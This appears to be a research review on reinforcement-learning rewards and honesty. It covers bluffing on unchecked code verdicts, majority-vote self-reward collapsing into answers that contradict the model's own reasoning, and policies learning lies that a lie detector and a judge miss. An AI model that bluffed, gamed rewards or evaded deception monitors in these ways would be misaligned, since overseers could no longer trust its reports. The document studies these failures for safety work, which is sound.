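- *b* for "correct", whether or not it was true
- *r* for "buggy" with a counterexample that the checker confirmed
- 0 for "buggy" with a counterexample that failed

The researchers had tests that would have exposed every bug, but they deliberately didn't run them when the model answered "correct". Each buggy program therefore stood in for one whose bug the available tests would miss. On these programs, a model that bluffs by answering "correct" is always rewarded, while one that attempts a counterexample is rewarded only if the counterexample works.

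Most of the experiments used logic puzzles instead of code. A puzzle lists some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The model can answer "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. The reward was 1 for "derivable" with a valid proof, *b* for "derivable" without one, and *r* for "underivable" with a valid list. A program could have checked both answers, but the researchers rewarded unproved claims to imitate the situation with code. Models rewarded only for valid proofs and lists stayed 90–99.5% honest, so when both answers can be checked, it is safest to reward only those that pass.

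The paper defines "honesty" as the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy, or the share of underivable puzzles that it calls underivable. This measures what the model says, and checking whether its internal representation disagrees requires a separate test.

### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the share of the model's attempts that the checker accepts. An attempt earns *pr* on average and a bluff earns *b*. In a GRPO group of *n* answers to a buggy program, *k* of them bluffs, the average advantages are:

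bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

In every group that contains both kinds of answer, training therefore favours whichever kind earns more reward on average. The baseline rule is that honesty persists when pr ÷ b is greater than 1.

*r* must be more than 1 ÷ 0.66 = 1.52 times *b* for a model with *p* = 0.66, but only 1.30 times *b* for a model with *p* = 0.77. The researchers set *r* between these values, at 1.39 times *b*, on the harder puzzles, whose proofs are three levels deep. The starting model had *p* = 0.66, and its honesty fell below 60% in all three runs. Extra training on only checked answers raised *p* to 0.77, and the improved model stayed honest in all three runs at the same payoff.

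They tested the rule in seven conditions. A run "collapsed" if honesty ended at 20% or less and "survived" if it ended at 60% or more. The last two columns give the values of pr ÷ b on either side of the threshold, with *p* measured before training.

| Task | *p* | Break-even r ÷ b | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level puzzles | 0.77 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
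| Two-level puzzles, after extra training | 0.86 | 1.16 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Three-level puzzles | 0.66 | 1.52 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Three-level puzzles, after extra training | 0.77 | 1.30 | – | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 1.36 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 1.41 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics with abstention | 0.701 | 1.43 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, which is good support for the rule because nothing in it was fitted to the data. The code results locate the threshold only roughly, and most entries in the last two columns are based on one or two runs. All the models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters.

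The rule also assumes that GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When all the attempts in a group succeed, their rewards differ from the bluffs' by only r − b. If that gap is small, the standard deviation is small too, and dividing by it strongly reinforces attempts. The researchers calculate that this division would lower the threshold on the two-level puzzles from pr ÷ b = 1 to about 0.77, but they didn't train a model to confirm it.

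### A control that pays at random

Some runs survived slightly below the threshold of 1, contrary to the baseline rule. Bottman and Oblomkov's explanation is that each update below the threshold makes attempts rarer but also improves those that remain, because the checker rewards only valid attempts. If *p* rises far enough before the attempts die out, honesty recovers.

To test this explanation, they ran a control that rewarded attempts at random. It gave each "underivable" answer to an underivable puzzle the payoff *r* with a probability equal to the starting model's *p*, whether or not the supporting list was valid. The expected payoff at the start of training was the same as with the checker, but the model could not raise it by producing valid lists more often.

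On the two-level puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, honesty dropped sharply in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to 68–85%, while in all four control runs honesty ended at 1% or less. With the checker, *p* rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the current ratio to about 1.07. A model could also raise *p* by attempting only easy puzzles, but that accounted for about 1 point of a 12-point gain in the validity of attempts during training.

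Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived and all nine control runs collapsed. The researchers also built a simulation of the race. Before the three-level runs at a ratio of 0.92 finished, they used it to estimate that each run with the checker had a 4–13% chance of surviving. None of the three survived, but they ended at 20–47% honesty, while the control runs fell to almost zero.

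So two rewards with the same average payoff can train opposite behaviour. A developer who estimates only the expected reward at the start would miss the difference.

### The early dip

Honesty often fell at first even when the ratio was above 1. The baseline rule considers only buggy programs, but the model also trains on correct ones, where "correct" is the right answer. Those updates make it more likely to say "correct" in general, including about buggy programs. The fuller condition for an update to increase honesty is:

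p̃r ÷ b > 1 + κ

κ = s × (W_o × c) ÷ (W_t × b)

The term κ measures the pull from the correct programs relative to the push from the buggy ones. Both can be defined using *h*, the model's probability of answering "buggy" about a given program. The product h(1 − h) is 0.25 if the model is equally likely to give either verdict and 0 if it always gives the same one.

- W_t is the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy programs, and W_o is the same sum over the correct ones.
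- p̃ is the success rate of attempts, weighted by h(1 − h), so programs on which the verdict never varies don't count.
- *c* is how much more the right answer pays than the wrong one on correct programs. In the code task it equals *b*.
- *s* is how strongly an update from correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, compared with an update from buggy programs. The researchers measured it from the model's gradients.

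For Qwen2.5-Coder, *s* was 0.89 and W_o ÷ W_t was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92 at the start. Honesty should rise immediately only if p̃r ÷ b exceeds 1.92, which corresponds to a pr ÷ b of about 2.1. As training makes the verdicts on correct programs nearly unanimous, W_o shrinks and κ falls towards zero. The baseline rule then determines where the run ends, if the model is still making attempts.

Honesty dipped only mildly on the two-level puzzles. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, it fell from 99% to 84–94%, then recovered to 94–98%. In the training samples, the two sides of the condition became equal after 11 to 18 updates, but honesty kept falling until updates 29 to 34. Part of the delay comes from the optimiser, which averages over past updates, so the early push away from honesty persists.

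The dip was severe on code. At a ratio of 1.25, Qwen2.5-Coder called 66% of buggy programs buggy before training, none after 30 updates, and 39% after 100. A developer who checked this run at update 30 would have seen a complete collapse, even though the reward was on the right side of the threshold.

Training only on buggy programs makes κ zero, and in the one run that did this, the dip disappeared. After 10 updates, the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy. But because training included no correct programs, nothing discouraged the model from calling those buggy too, and by update 30 it did so every time.

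### The cost of paying too much

The influence between the two kinds of program also runs the other way. A large payoff for finding bugs makes the model more inclined to say "buggy" about everything. Above a certain ratio, this push outweighs the pull from the correct programs:

p̃r ÷ b = 1 + (W_o × c) ÷ (s′ × W_t × b)

Here s′ measures how strongly updates from buggy programs shift the verdict on correct ones. Based on the measured values, the ceiling is a plain ratio of about 2.15–2.2 for both code models. The researchers trained each model once below this ceiling and once above it.

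| pr ÷ b | Qwen: buggy called buggy | Qwen: correct called correct | Phi: buggy called buggy | Phi: correct called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models reported the largest share of bugs, but they also called about half of the correct programs buggy. The test set had equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, so averaging the two columns gives each model's accuracy. Qwen's accuracy rose from 73% to 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and fell to 69% at a ratio of 3.

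Honesty rises from the start at a ratio of about 2.1, just below the ceiling, so in practice a developer would have to accept either an early dip in honesty or some false alarms. According to the formulas, a larger share of correct programs in the training data would raise both points, so a ratio that suits one mix of programs may not suit another.

Bottman and Oblomkov point to a similar side effect in work by Cheng and colleagues (2026), who trained a model not to agree with false mathematical statements. The share of true statements that the model called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%.

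### Generous pay followed by a cut

A high ratio early in training protects the attempts while the model improves, but a permanently high ratio can distort its other answers. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest a schedule with two stages:

1. Train with the checker at a ratio above 1, so that *p* rises.
2. Measure *p* again on the trained model. Once the new *p* would keep the ratio above 1 at the lower payoff, cut to that payoff.

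Training on the two-level puzzles ran for 100 updates at a ratio of 3. The payoff was then cut to a level that would have given the starting model a ratio of 0.95, but *p* had risen to 0.866 by then, so the actual ratio was 1.06. Honesty stayed at 89–99% for another 100 updates. In the runs that used this payoff from the beginning, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering.

On the three-level puzzles, the generous stage rewarded only valid answers and lasted 200 updates. The researchers then switched to the payoff with *r* at 1.39 times *b*, a setting where the starting model had failed. In three runs with this schedule, honesty never fell below 67% and ended at 78–82%. In the runs without a generous stage, it dropped to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. The comparison somewhat favors the schedule, because the models that followed it had 200 more updates in total.

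The check matters during the generous stage as well. When the researchers gave rewards at random in that stage, *p* stayed at about 0.76, and after they cut the payoff, honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. They haven't tried the schedule on code, where the low ceiling would make it most useful.

### What the model still represents after a collapse

A model that labels an underivable puzzle "derivable" may still detect that it is underivable, or it may have lost the ability to tell the difference. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on the two-level puzzles with a linear probe, which read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered. They trained the probe on the starting model, where it was 99% accurate, then applied it unchanged to the trained models. For comparison, they also trained a new probe on each trained model. The reward did not use any of these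 probes.

| Measure | Ten collapsed runs |
|---|---|
| Share of underivable puzzles the model called underivable | 0–1% |
| Accuracy of the frozen probe with its original cut-off | 51–73% |
| AUROC of the frozen probe | 0.92–0.99 |
| Accuracy of the refit probe | 97.5–98.8% |

The refit probe shows that the activations still encoded whether a puzzle was derivable, and the frozen probe's high AUROC shows that they did so along nearly the same direction as before training. But the frozen probe labels any score above 0 "derivable", and in the collapsed runs the average score for underivable puzzles had risen to between +2 and +13. As a result, it labelled 55–98% of underivable puzzles "derivable", much as the model itself did. Its AUROC stayed high because derivable puzzles still scored far higher, at +22 to +27.

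The starting probe was weaker on the three-level puzzles, at about 90% accuracy. In the six collapsed runs there, its AUROC was still 0.90–0.95.

These results support the word "bluffing", though the researchers didn't edit the activations to check that the model still uses this information.

A developer monitoring with the frozen probe at its original cut-off would have missed most of the false answers in these runs. To reset the cut-off, the developer would need fresh examples from the trained model on questions with known answers.

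## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Agreement among a model's answers can serve as a reward without outside evidence. Researchers have used it mainly for mathematics and science questions, where a program can extract the final answers and count how many match.

### Why agreement looks like evidence

If several people work on a problem separately and get the same number, that number is probably right, because there are many ways to go wrong and usually only one right answer. The same reasoning applies to samples from a model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula. If each of N samples is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and N is odd, the chance that most of them are right is the sum, over every *k* greater than N/2, of:

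(number of ways to choose *k* of the N samples) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

Majority voting amplifies the model's existing tendency to be right or wrong on a question. If each sample has a probability *p* of being right, then with *p* at 0.6, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 samples and about 98% of the time with 101. With *p* at 0.4, it is right 25% of the time with 11 samples and 2% with 101. If there are only two possible answers, the model's most common answer is right only when *p* is above one half, as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. With more possible answers, the right one can win with a smaller share if the other samples are split among several wrong answers. For example, a right answer with 30% of the samples beats ten wrong answers with 7% each.

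The comparison with separate people is weak because samples from one model, though drawn separately, come from the same parameters and training data, so they can all contain the same error. Extra samples then show more precisely which answer the model gives most often, but they add no evidence that the answer is true.

Two methods from 2022 used consistency without training the model on it. Self-consistency decoding samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer, so a wrong vote affects only that answer and doesn't change the model. Contrast-consistent search, by Collin Burns and colleagues, uses unlabeled data to find a direction in the model's activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Truth has this property, but so do other features that flip when a statement is negated, such as whether most people believe the statement.

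### How a vote becomes a reward

The majority-vote reward is 1 if a sample's final answer matches the most common answer in its group, and 0 otherwise. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a version called Self-Rewarded Training, in which the labels come from the policy's own votes and change as the policy changes. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) applies the same reward to the test questions, without using the correct answers.

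Suppose the policy answers the Harrison question eight times. Five samples name *All Things Must Pass* and three name *Wonderwall Music*, the right answer. The average reward from the vote is 0.625. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

| Answer | Samples | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *All Things Must Pass* (false) | 5 | +0.375 | −0.375 |
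| *Wonderwall Music* (true) | 3 | −0.625 | +0.625 |

Because the majority is wrong, the vote exactly reverses the training signal. If the five had been right and the three wrong, the vote would have given the same advantages as the reference answer.

The update makes the false answer more common, so it is more likely to win the next vote too. Once all eight samples agree, the advantages are all zero, and training on this question can't bring the true answer back.

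Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state the general result as a proposition. Under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the policy's most likely answer converges to 1 as training proceeds, whether or not that answer is true. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a similar theorem. They assume that the winning answer never changes and that each update makes it more likely. If its probability is now *p*, the ideal policy after one round gives it:

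p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With the KL coefficient β at 0.5, a false answer's probability rises from 0.625 to 0.925 after one round and 0.989 after two. Real updates produce only part of this increase in each round.

In the theorem, the reference model changes along with the policy, so nothing keeps the probability from rising. A fixed reference model would keep the ideal policy's probability at 0.925 in this example. But with a coefficient as small as 0.04, the formula gives a probability of almost exactly 1, so even a fixed reference model would offer no protection.

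### Collapse in practice

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with the vote and once with reference answers. On three sets of contest problems, the model trained with the vote at first matched or beat the one trained with reference answers, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples, but performance eventually degraded under nearly every setting. With the most stable combination, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

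Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. Performance rose, then collapsed after 500 steps. The paper prints two answers from step 846. One question asks how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, and the model's reasoning reaches the right figure, 68.4 grams. The other asks for the top speed of a wheel driven by a torque against friction, and the reasoning contains the right formula. Yet both answers end with "0", and both earned the full reward because every sample in the group ended the same way. The researchers report that the policy did this regardless of the problem. Zhang, Yao and colleagues had warned a year earlier that a policy could exploit majority voting in this way.

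Under this reward, a policy that solves a problem correctly in 80% of samples and makes various errors in the rest averages 0.8, while a policy that always answers "0" gets 1. But "0" gets no reward as long as most samples still give 68.4 grams, so the habit of answering "0" probably began on hard questions where no answer was clearly the most common, then spread through the parameters that all questions share. It looks like a failure of honesty as well as accuracy, since the final answer contradicts what the model has just worked out.

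Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra training on mathematics, improved with majority voting in this comparison. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose.

In another experiment, agreement soon stopped bringing any further accuracy. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 contest problems. Agreement rose much faster with the vote than with reference answers. Around step 125, after agreement had hit its ceiling, accuracy levelled off. Their results for this model on three benchmarks were:

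| Benchmark | Before training | Majority vote | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

Voting produced large gains before it stalled. The gap between the last two columns also overstates the disadvantage of voting, because these runs train on the test questions, and a policy trained with the reference answers can partly memorise them.

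### Why wrong votes can still teach

Early gains like these are hard to explain if voting only strengthens the model's existing answer to each question. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the questions can't be treated separately, because each training step adds up the updates from a whole batch and applies the sum to parameters that all the questions share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, they found that a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore hardly affects its own question. The effect of wrong labels depends on whether those in a batch all push the parameters in the same direction.

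Suppose 64 wrong labels each cause an error of length 1 in the update. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the length of their sum is about √64, or 8. If they all point the same way, the length is 64. The updates from correct labels share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh scattered errors.

Wilson and colleagues make this exact. Let ε be the share of questions with a wrong majority. Let s_e and s_g be the typical sizes of the errors and of the updates from reference answers, and let ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely each set is aligned. As the batch grows, the misdirected part of the update, relative to the size of the reference update, approaches:

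ε × (s_e ÷ s_g) × √(ρ_e ÷ ρ_g)

If the errors share no direction, ρ_e and the limit are both zero, no matter how many labels are wrong. Otherwise, no batch size removes the misdirection.

To test this, the researchers computed the updates from voting and from reference answers on the same samples, using five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After a correction for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on every model. They then damaged the rewards in controlled ways on Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

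| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with the reference update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Reference answers, with random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Reference answers, with flips based on length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Reference answers, with flips based on length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The correction can push an estimate slightly above 1. The length rule flipped the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. Random flips left the direction intact, but the same number of flips made by a shared rule ruined it.

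The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 256 questions per step. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of those 76. Training also helped on questions outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

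Even so, rewards based on reference answers led to higher accuracy. On all of MATH-500, voting rewards raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while reference-answer rewards raised it to 84.5%. Single-sample accuracy rose almost as much with voting rewards as with reference-answer rewards (23.7 points against 26.2), so voting rewards mainly taught the model to give its majority answer more often.

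Wilson and colleagues expect voting to work when errors are specific to each question, the questions are fresh and varied, and the labels come from the current policy. They expect it to fail on widely shared misconceptions, or when questions repeat often enough for their errors to add up. A policy that answers "0" to everything makes the same error on every question. The two experiments also differed greatly in how often questions repeated. At 64 questions per step, the science run of Rahman and colleagues had gone through its 1,024 questions about 53 times by step 846. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps, using 5,120 questions from a set of about 29,000. Even in that short run, errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

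This is weaker support for voting on factual questions, because misconceptions are among the falsehoods a detector most needs to catch. The training evidence also comes from one Qwen model on mathematics, and Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

### Which answer wins

When a model trains repeatedly on the same question, one answer eventually takes over. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) worked out how to predict which one. They trained adapters for three models on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and counted a question as locked in when one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the question sets they trained on for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and the winning answer kept its lead on all of them.

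The outcome depends first on how far ahead the leading answer starts. If each answer had its own separate parameter, the chance that the runner-up wins would be:

1 − Φ(gap ÷ (σ × √η))

The gap is the initial difference between the logits of the two leading answers, where logits are the scores that the model turns into probabilities. η is the effective step size, and σ measures the noise from voting in small groups. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at zero, so two tied answers have equal chances.

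In one simulation, with groups of eight and a step size of 0.02, the runner-up won 30% of the time. By the formula, reducing the step size to 0.005 would cut the runner-up's chances to about 15%. Smaller steps average over more votes, so luck matters less and the initial leader wins more often, which improves accuracy only if the leader is right.

In a real network, the answers share parameters, so pushing down the third and fourth choices also moves the top two. Whichever of the top two is more strongly connected to the lower choices falls with them, and can lose even if it started slightly ahead. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover. They measured these connections before training and used them to simulate which answer would win. Without fitting anything to the results, they predicted the winners better than a logistic model fitted to those results. When they ignored the differences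 between connections, they had to make the step size 12 to 40 times larger to match the results.

So a wrong answer wins if it starts well ahead. It can also win from a close start through luck or spillover, as can a right answer that starts slightly behind. A developer could use the calculation to find the questions whose outcome is in doubt, but not to tell which answer is true. The calculation also applies only to single-token answers, such as the letter of an option.

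### Repairs and the information they add

Most fixes change where the vote comes from or how long it runs. They can slow a collapse or block one route to it, but few add any evidence about the right answer.

| Repair | Outside information | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Labels fixed before training | None | Stops the labels drifting with the policy, but keeps the base model's errors |
| Slowly updated teacher | None | Delays the drift |
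| Agreement across rephrased questions | Almost none | Removes some errors that depend on wording |
| Penalty for low diversity | None | Slows the move to a single answer |
| Stopping early | A few known answers, if used to choose the moment | Avoids the later damage |
| Reference answers or outside checks | Yes | Can correct a wrong majority |

A developer can take the base model's majority answers once and keep them as fixed labels. A policy that drifts towards "0" then loses reward, because the labels don't drift with it. But the labels also don't improve as the policy does, so every wrong majority answer stays in the training data. Wilson and colleagues found that such labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced far less of the reference update.

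An experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that a policy can tolerate many wrong labels if the labels don't change during training. They replaced the reference answers for up to 70% of the questions with the model's own most common wrong answer. The Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science, but once half the labels were wrong, Llama got worse, and so did Qwen on graph problems. At least 30% of the labels were still reference answers, so this is better evidence for mixing in some true labels than for keeping a set of votes fixed.

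**A slow teacher.** *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes taking the votes from a second copy of the model that follows the policy slowly. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) gives the update:

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current policy

The teacher never changes if α is 1 and is identical to the current policy if α is 0. If α is 0.99, the starting model still makes up 37% of the teacher after 100 steps, but less than 1% after 500. Bad behavior in the policy therefore takes longer to affect the labels and is less likely to develop, but if it persists long enough, the teacher will show it too.

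**Rephrased questions.** *Co-rewarding* also uses the majority answer to a rephrased question to label the original, and vice versa. This exposes the disagreement when a model answers *Wonderwall Music* to one wording and *All Things Must Pass* to the other. It doesn't correct a misconception that leads to the same wrong answer under both wordings, and a model can still agree with itself by answering "0" to both.

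Yang, Xia and colleagues also use the samples to reduce the weight of questions that produce very few different answers. Together with a more elaborate vote, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 22.1% to 23.5% at best. The method also reduces the weight of questions that the model answers consistently because it knows the answer.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues check, at each step of the reasoning, whether the model finds its own final answer more likely than the other answers in the group. On MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, this was true of 82% of the steps in correct responses and 24% in incorrect ones. The test might catch a response that works out 68.4 grams and then answers "0", as long as some other sample still gives 68.4. Once every sample gives "0", there is no other answer to compare it with, and the response passes at every step. The gains over plain voting were small. On MATH-500,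 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.4% with this method and 78.2% with voting.

**Stopping early.** A developer can decide when to stop by testing the model on a small set of questions with known answers, which don't need to be used for training. The reward can't guide this decision because it keeps rising through the collapse. Without known answers, a developer could stop when agreement reaches its ceiling, which is roughly when accuracy levelled off for Yang, Xia and colleagues. Small training sets avoided collapse in experiments by He and colleagues, even when the model's initial answers were all wrong, because the changes stayed local. They recommend limiting intrinsic rewards, such as voting, to brief training on a small set of test questions.

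**Evidence from outside.** He and colleagues see more promise in checks that don't depend on the model's own judgments, such as running a program or checking a formal proof. The knowledge checklist described earlier starts from the model's own samples but keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that rewards become more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as they rely less on independent evidence.

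A model can also get outside information before the voting starts. Rahman and colleagues first trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on worked solutions to 43,500 problems, all with correct final answers. Training with majority voting then improved the model substantially, whereas the standard instruction-tuned version had either not improved or got worse. When they left the reasoning out of the worked solutions, majority voting no longer helped.

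## Using a lie detector to label preference data

Careful human review can supply the outside evidence that majority voting lacks, but it is expensive. Cundy (2025), in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, estimates that closely checking one transcript from a coding agent for deception could cost thousands of dollars. A cheaper reviewer may miss a lie and even prefer the dishonest response, since a model that lies can claim to have solved a problem it couldn't solve.

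Cundy and Gleave tested a way to ration the expensive reviews, which they call Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD):

1. Costly, expert labellers mark a small part of the data as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer trains a lie detector on those labels and runs it on the rest of the data.
3. Answers that the detector flags go to the costly labellers, who prefer the truth. All other answers go to cheap labellers, who prefer lies when nothing warns them.
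4. The policy trains on the resulting preferences.

A developer who gives labellers an alarm for suspicious answers is doing much the same thing. The detector affects only the labels and never scores the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. But SOLiD still leaves an incentive to lie, because a lie that the detector misses earns a higher reward than the truth. The experiments tested whether the policy would learn to tell such lies during training.

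### DolusChat and the simulated labellers

The researchers built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 simulated conversations written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each has a system prompt containing several facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. An answer counts as deceptive if something earlier in the conversation directly contradicts it. In one conversation, a log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and mentions that usage is growing.

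Most runs used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers set aside 5% of the data for the final evaluation and 5% for the detector, which left 58,500 pairs for training the policy. The detector's AUROC was 0.993. Changing its threshold varied the share of lies it caught from about 35% to 99.8%, but catching more than 99% meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers.

A formula stood in for the labellers. It gave a reward of 2 to a lie that the detector missed, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a lie that the detector caught. The chance that a labeller preferred the lie in a pair was:

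e^(lie's reward) ÷ (e^(lie's reward) + e^(truth's reward))

A missed lie therefore wins 73% of the time, and a caught lie wins 12% of the time. The paper reports 5% for caught lies, which doesn't match its own formula. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a plain-language summary from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the truthful answer an 88% chance of beating a caught lie, which matches the 12% figure.

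The researchers fine-tuned Llama on the preferred answers to get a reference model. For the GRPO runs, they then trained a reward model to predict the preferences and used its scores to train the policy, with a default KL coefficient of 0.1. For the DPO runs, they trained the policy directly on the preference pairs. They used GPT-4o to classify whether the trained policies' answers were deceptive, and its labels matched human labels in 91 of 100 cases.

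### What a lie earns

If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a lie picked at random earns on average:

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

The truth always earns 1, so a random lie earns less than the truth once *t* is above 1/3. Similarly, under the preference labels, a random lie wins fewer than half of its comparisons once *t* is above about 0.38. A policy that lied without regard to the detector should therefore become honest at a TPR of about 40%.

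The GRPO policies needed a much stronger detector. They lied in most of their answers until the TPR reached roughly 70% (different parts of the paper put the change at around 60% and 75%). These are results for single policies, each tested on 100 prompts, with the untrained model for comparison:

| Training | Detector's TPR | Average reward of a random lie | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
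| None | – | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

With the 57% detector, random lies earned far less reward than the truth, but the policy lied almost all the time. Lying earns more reward than telling the truth only if the detector misses more than two thirds of the policy's lies, and this one missed only 43% of the lies in the dataset. This suggests that the policy had learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector misses. Nearly all of its answers scored below the threshold used in training, which supports this explanation.

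The break-even point depends on the chosen rewards. If a missed lie earned 5 instead of 2, a random lie would have a higher expected reward than a truthful answer until the TPR reached two thirds. A developer can't know the equivalent rewards for real labellers in advance, so neither 1/3 nor 70% is a safe target in general.

### Lies that the judge missed

The true rates of lying were probably higher than the paper reports, especially for the policies that evaded the detector. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a follow-up from the same team, compares the original instructions for the GPT-4o judge with stricter ones that also count misleading omissions. On 200 answers from a policy trained with a detector TPR of 70%, the judge labeled 57.5% deceptive under the original instructions and 74.0% under the stricter ones. The two sets of verdicts differed on 33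 answers. A human annotator who couldn't see the verdicts agreed with the stricter version on 28 of the 33.

On answers from the untrained model, the gap was much smaller, at 23.5% against 30.0%. The trained policy more often played down a problem, left out its own part in it or changed the subject, and the original judge tended to pass such answers. Training against one detector therefore also produced lies that a separate judge was more likely to miss.

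### Why a strong detector worked

The rewards alone can't explain why strong detectors produced honest policies. Even when the detector catches 95% of lies, a missed lie gets a reward of 2, so the policy with the highest reward would tell only lies that the detector misses.

Cundy and Gleave's explanation is that the training data contained too few missed lies for the reward model to learn what sets them apart, so it treated them like the caught ones. With 58,500 pairs, a TPR of 57% leaves about 25,000 missed lies in the data, but a TPR of 95% leaves only about 2,900.

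To test this, the researchers trained another reward model on the exact rewards instead of the noisier preferences. It recognised about 70% of the missed lies at a TPR of around 60%, about 35% at 88%, and almost none close to 100%. The researchers doubt that this is the full explanation. Between TPRs of 70% and 88%, recognition fell only from 55% to 35%, while the policy's lying rate fell from about 90% to 25%. A sudden change is still plausible, because GRPO reinforces whichever kind of answer scores higher, and a small change in the scores can change which kind that is.

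Policies trained with the more accurate reward model needed a detector with a TPR of about 75%, instead of 60%, to become honest. So part of the safety at high TPRs comes from a weakness in the reward model, which a developer would normally try to fix. More data could also remove this weakness if the explanation is right, because a dataset ten times as large, labeled using a detector with a 95% TPR, would contain as many missed lies as this one would with a 50% TPR.

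### The KL penalty

The KL penalty had a large effect when the detector was mediocre. At a true positive rate (TPR) of about 68%, policies with a KL coefficient below 0.05 told undetected lies in around 90% of their answers. With a coefficient of 0.5, deception fell to about 25%. With the weakest penalties, the answers became repetitive, reusing the same template with a few details from the prompt. At a TPR of about 91%, changing the coefficient made much less difference.

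Lambert's formula for the ideal policy shows why the coefficient matters so much. Suppose the reference model lies in 22% of its answers, as the untrained Llama did, and the detector misses 32% of those lies. About 7% of the reference model's answers are then undetected lies, and 78% are true. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, so its probability relative to the truth grows by a factor of e^(1 ÷ β):

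| Coefficient β | Factor gained by undetected lies | Share of lies in the ideal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the reward model reproduces the rewards exactly, so they won't match the experiments closely. At a TPR of 91% and a coefficient of 0.1, the formula predicts over 99% lies, but the policies in the experiment stayed mostly honest. The penalty at that coefficient is far too weak to explain their honesty, which is consistent with the reward model having failed to recognise the lies that the detector missed.

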